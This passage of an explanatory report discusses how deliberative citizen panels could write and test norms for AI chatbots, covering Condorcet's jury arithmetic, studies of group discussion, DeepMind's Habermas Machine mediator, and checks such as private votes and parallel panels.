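The same paper compares people with groups of five AI agents, which ran on late-2025 models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 and discussed topics from 12 real citizens' assemblies. On an automated index of how respectful and well justified the discussions were, the agents scored 2.94 out of 4 and a human forum scored 2.98. But with detailed instructions on how to deliberate, the agents' score rose by only about 0.03, compared with 0.10 for people. The agents' views were also about a third as diverse as people's at the start. In a small pilot, assigning the agents viewpoints taken from real participants made their views more diverse than people's but did not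 raise their score. A developer can't assume that AI agents have reasoned about a norm as a human panel would just because they discuss it politely.

### Trying the norms on concrete cases

A panel can also test its norms on cases it has not yet discussed. Say it has adopted the medicine rule with an exception for health professionals. The organisers write 20 new requests, each with two possible answers, and every member privately picks the better answer. Two people from outside the panel independently apply the written norms to the same requests.

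The two outsiders might agree on what the norms require for 15 of the 20 requests, and 12 of those answers might match the panel's majority. They might disagree on the other five, for instance because nobody decided whether a student nurse counts as a professional. The three mismatches might include the vitamin tablet request, where the rule is to refer the user to a doctor but nearly every panel member prefers a direct answer.

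To find the cause of a mismatch, the organisers can compare each member's votes on the norms with her own verdicts on the cases. If most members contradict themselves, they probably didn't foresee what the rule would do. If each member is consistent, the cause is the discursive dilemma. Explaining the rule again won't help then, and the panel has to choose one of the ways to resolve the dilemma.

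When a group's norm conflicts with its verdict on a case, the group has to decide which to change. Rawls recommended working back and forth between principles and judgements about cases until they fit, a state he called reflective equilibrium. This method doesn't specify which should change. List and Pettit observe that some people are surer of a general principle and others of the particular case, so what one person concludes, another may take as a starting point.

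Developers have done parts of this test. OpenAI compared people's rankings of answers with the Model Spec, and Hitzig and colleagues checked whether people's criteria predicted their rankings. Neither project had participants look at the mismatches and revise their norms, the step that would show whether they stand by those norms.

### Why independence matters

How often a second panel would reach the same norms depends partly on how independently the members judge. The mathematics dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet analysed majority votes by people who are each more likely to be right than wrong. If five independent raters are each right 70% of the time, the chance is about 31% that exactly three are right, 36% that exactly four are, and 17% that all five are, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. If everyone follows the first speaker, the group is right only as often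 as she is, which is 70% of the time.

Independence helps only if the raters tend to be right. If five independent raters are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right 32% of the time, so the majority would be right more often if they all copied one rater.

Condorcet's calculation needs a correct answer, because without one "right 70% of the time" has no meaning. Whether two medicines interact is a matter of fact, and a developer can estimate how often raters get it right. But there is no answer key for measuring raters' accuracy on whether a chatbot should respect an adult's wish to fast, even if that question has a true answer. Agreement among a large majority of independent people may be a good reason to adopt a norm, but the calculation doesn't show that they are probably right.

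Similar arithmetic can still describe how reliably panels reach the same verdict. If 70% of the public would support a norm after studying it, 84% of random five-person panels would have a majority for it, provided the members judge independently. Two such panels would agree about 73% of the time. If everyone on each panel follows the first speaker, the two panels would agree 58% of the time.

Larger panels are more reliable, but the benefit shrinks when members of a discussion group influence each other. With 100 independent members, the margin of error for 70% support is about 9 percentage points. If the members sit in 20 groups of five and each group follows its first speaker, the panel contains only 20 independent opinions and the margin is about 20 points. Real groups fall in between. Organisers should therefore report how much the groups differ, as well as how many people took part.

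### When discussion helps and when it harms

In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate quantities such as the population density of Switzerland, and let some of them see other people's estimates before revising their own. Those students' estimates moved closer together but did not become more accurate as a group, and the students became more confident. A developer who judged quality by agreement or confidence would have thought the estimates had improved.

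In 2018 Joaquin Navajas and colleagues reported a different result from a live event in Buenos Aires with more than 5,000 people. Audience members first answered questions on their own, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. Many then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on an answer. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers.

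The two studies are compatible. The Zurich students saw numbers without reasons, so they could copy an estimate but not tell whether it was good. Members of the Buenos Aires groups could explain how they had arrived at a figure, and the groups did not hear each other, so one group's mistake did not spread to the rest. Organisers who want both discussion and independence can hold separate small discussions and combine the results. With norms, however, they can't check whether the discussions have improved the answer.

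A group also has to use the information its members exchange. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which 414 people worked in groups to choose the best candidate in a task with a correct answer. Some groups had no AI facilitator, some had one that worked with the group as a whole, and some had one that worked with individual members. The group-level facilitator was best at bringing out the facts in favour of the right candidate. But groups with the individual-level facilitator made better use of what they knew, and they nearly always chose correctly if at least one member had enough information to identify the best candidate.

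Studies in which raters discuss disputed labels are closer to ordinary feedback. In 2018 Mike Schaekermann and colleagues had online workers judge what a sentence stated, a task with fairly objective answers, and whether product reviews were sarcastic. The workers then discussed the cases on which they had disagreed. Discussion made their answers more accurate, but some disagreements remained. Whether they resolved a case depended on how divided they had been, why they disagreed, and how much and how well they discussed it. In a later study by Schaekermann and colleagues, specialists classifying stages of sleep also did not resolve all their disputes through structured discussion.

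A developer can sort its disputed items by whether the raters' reasons changed when they reached agreement. If one rater points out a sentence the other had overlooked, the agreed label is probably better than the original ones. If both give the same reasons before and after the discussion and one gives way, as the GlobalLogic worker described, the agreed label is probably worse.

### The Habermas Machine

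People can also look for common ground without speaking to each other. Google DeepMind built an AI mediator for this and named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. A round takes about 15 minutes:

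1. Around five people privately write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A reward model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a simulated election selects the best.
4. The participants rank several of the selected statements and privately criticise the winner.
5. The system writes revised statements, which the participants rank again.

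To compare their AI mediator with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups and had one member of each write statements. These members received some training, and a bonus whenever their group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The human mediators were amateurs, and their groups skipped the round of criticism. The AI's statements were also longer (126 words on average, against 105), but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but not fairer as summaries or more likely to include the minority's view.

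The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the shares of a group on each side of the question. If four people out of five agree with a position and one disagrees, agreement is 80 − 20 = 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average after groups used the machine. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. A comparison group whose members only read and rated each other's opinions did not move closer together, so the mediated process probably had an effect.

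People moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, but the statements still reflected minority opinions. These made up 29% of opinions in divided groups, and the researchers estimated their weight at 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

None of this shows why people agreed. Flechtner calls the result "underdetermined", because participants may have worked through each other's reasons or the machine may have found wording that nobody minded. Surveying participants about their considerations and options before and after deliberation, as the Deliberative Reason Index does, could help to distinguish these explanations. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises two further objections. Volpe argues that Habermas himself did not want deliberation steered towards consensus, and Palomo Hernández argues that choosing what the system should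 maximise already takes a position on what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of views, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of their remaining disagreement.

That reply works better for a summary of opinion than for a norm. Everyone might approve of "Chatbots should respect users' choices while taking their safety seriously", but it doesn't settle what a model should tell the person who wants to fast. The machine also doesn't check facts, so if all five opinions rest on the same error, the statement may repeat it.

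### Whether another mediator would change the result

A group can approve of two statements equally even if they would lead a model to act differently. For example, after reading the same five opinions, one mediator might write that a chatbot should recommend a doctor unless the user has already seen one. Another might write that it should answer the question and mention a doctor if the risk is serious. Perhaps 80% of the group would endorse each statement, but a nurse checking a dose would get a direct answer only under the second.

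Giving the same opinions to several mediators and comparing what their statements imply would show how often this happens, but Tessler and colleagues did not run that test. They report that opinions also converged in rounds that the human mediator won. This suggests that the procedure itself, and not just the AI, brings people together, but different mediators could lead them to different positions. Their specially trained model also performed better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger Google model that had only received instructions, so mediators are not interchangeable.

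*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) studied live discussions in which groups decided how to allocate money to charities while an AI facilitated. One experiment varied the AI model and another varied the facilitation strategy. Facilitation did not significantly change how far the groups moved towards consensus, but it did influence the direction of their decisions. Participants still preferred it to having no facilitator. An organiser who checked only satisfaction and the level of agreement would have missed this influence.

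Having an AI judge compare the mediators' statements would take little effort, but the results would be hard to trust. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had several language models summarise opinions from a set of 3,000 on ten public questions, and collected 4,500 human judgements of the summaries from the perspective of individual contributors. Ready-made AI judges matched the human judgements only to a limited degree. It would be safer to show the group the statements from two AI systems and a trained person in random order, without saying who wrote which, and then apply each statement to the same 20 requests. If all three statements lead to the same verdict on 19 requests, the choice of mediator hardly matters, but if they do so on only 11, the norm depends partly on the mediator.

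### Private votes before and after

A private vote shows whether people changed their minds or only their public position. Suppose 11 of 20 panel members privately support the medicine rule before a discussion, 18 raise their hands for it at the end, and 13 support it in a secret ballot a few minutes later. Private support rose by two, and about five other people raised their hands for a rule they didn't privately support.

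Niemeyer and colleagues' forums used private surveys at both points, as did the groups that used the Habermas Machine. But even when people give their opinions privately, a large change in opinion can come from a poor discussion. *Small Differences that Matter* (Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville, 2014) reports an experiment in Geneva on the political rights of foreigners. Some participants had to take a position at the outset, some did not, and some reflected first. Opinions changed most among those who did not have to take a position, but they showed no measurable learning, their discussions were poor, and they were influenced most by their group.

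Organisers have a reason to ask people to write down their position and reasons before anyone speaks. If these notes stay private, people can compare their later view with what they wrote, without having a public commitment to defend.

### Parallel panels and later polls

The most direct test of reliability is to run the whole process more than once. Tessler and colleagues came close to this in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people who resembled the UK population. In three weekly one-hour sessions, separate small groups used the Habermas Machine to discuss the same nine questions. On five questions, opinions across the groups tended to move in a consistent direction. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. The evidence was weaker for three other questions, and views on the ninth, Brexit,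 did not move.

Groups that move in the same direction may still write different norms. With support for easier asylum at 51%, two randomly chosen groups of five would reach opposite majorities about half the time. All the groups also had the same mediator. Tessler and colleagues checked for bias by testing whether groups whose statements leaned further towards one side also moved further that way, and found no clear link. This test can detect a lean that varies between groups, but it would miss one shared by all the statements.

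Three citizens' juries in Scotland came closer to writing norms. In 2013 and 2014, Jennifer Roberts, Oliver Escobar and colleagues asked juries in three communities to draw up principles for deciding about wind farms. The juries' lists shared themes but differed. Some of the difference may reflect local experience with wind farms, and some may be chance. To separate the two, organisers would need at least two panels from each community.

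A developer could draw two panels from the same population to produce norms for an AI, and give each panel its own briefing team, moderators and editors. The developer could then apply both sets of norms to the same test cases and count how often they lead to the same answer. Comparing the wording instead would be misleading, because different sentences can require the same behaviour and similar ones can require different behaviour. If the answers differ, the developer can repeat the process and change only one part, such as the editors, to find the source of the difference.

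Polling the same people later shows whether they still support what they adopted. In 2019, more than 500 American voters spent a weekend discussing national issues at an event called America in One Room. About a year later, James Fishkin and colleagues surveyed them and a control group again, and found that the two groups still differed in how they intended to vote and how they did vote. This is good evidence that deliberation can have lasting effects, but it is hard to tell from someone's vote for a candidate whether they still support a particular policy. A panel that wrote norms for a chatbot would need to vote again on the norms themselves.

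If support for the medicine rule falls by ten points among both the panel and the control group, something in the news has probably changed people's minds, and the developer may have good reason to reopen the question. If it falls only among the panel, the effect of the discussion has probably worn off, or members have since thought of objections that nobody raised at the time. Asking members why they changed their minds would help distinguish between these two explanations.
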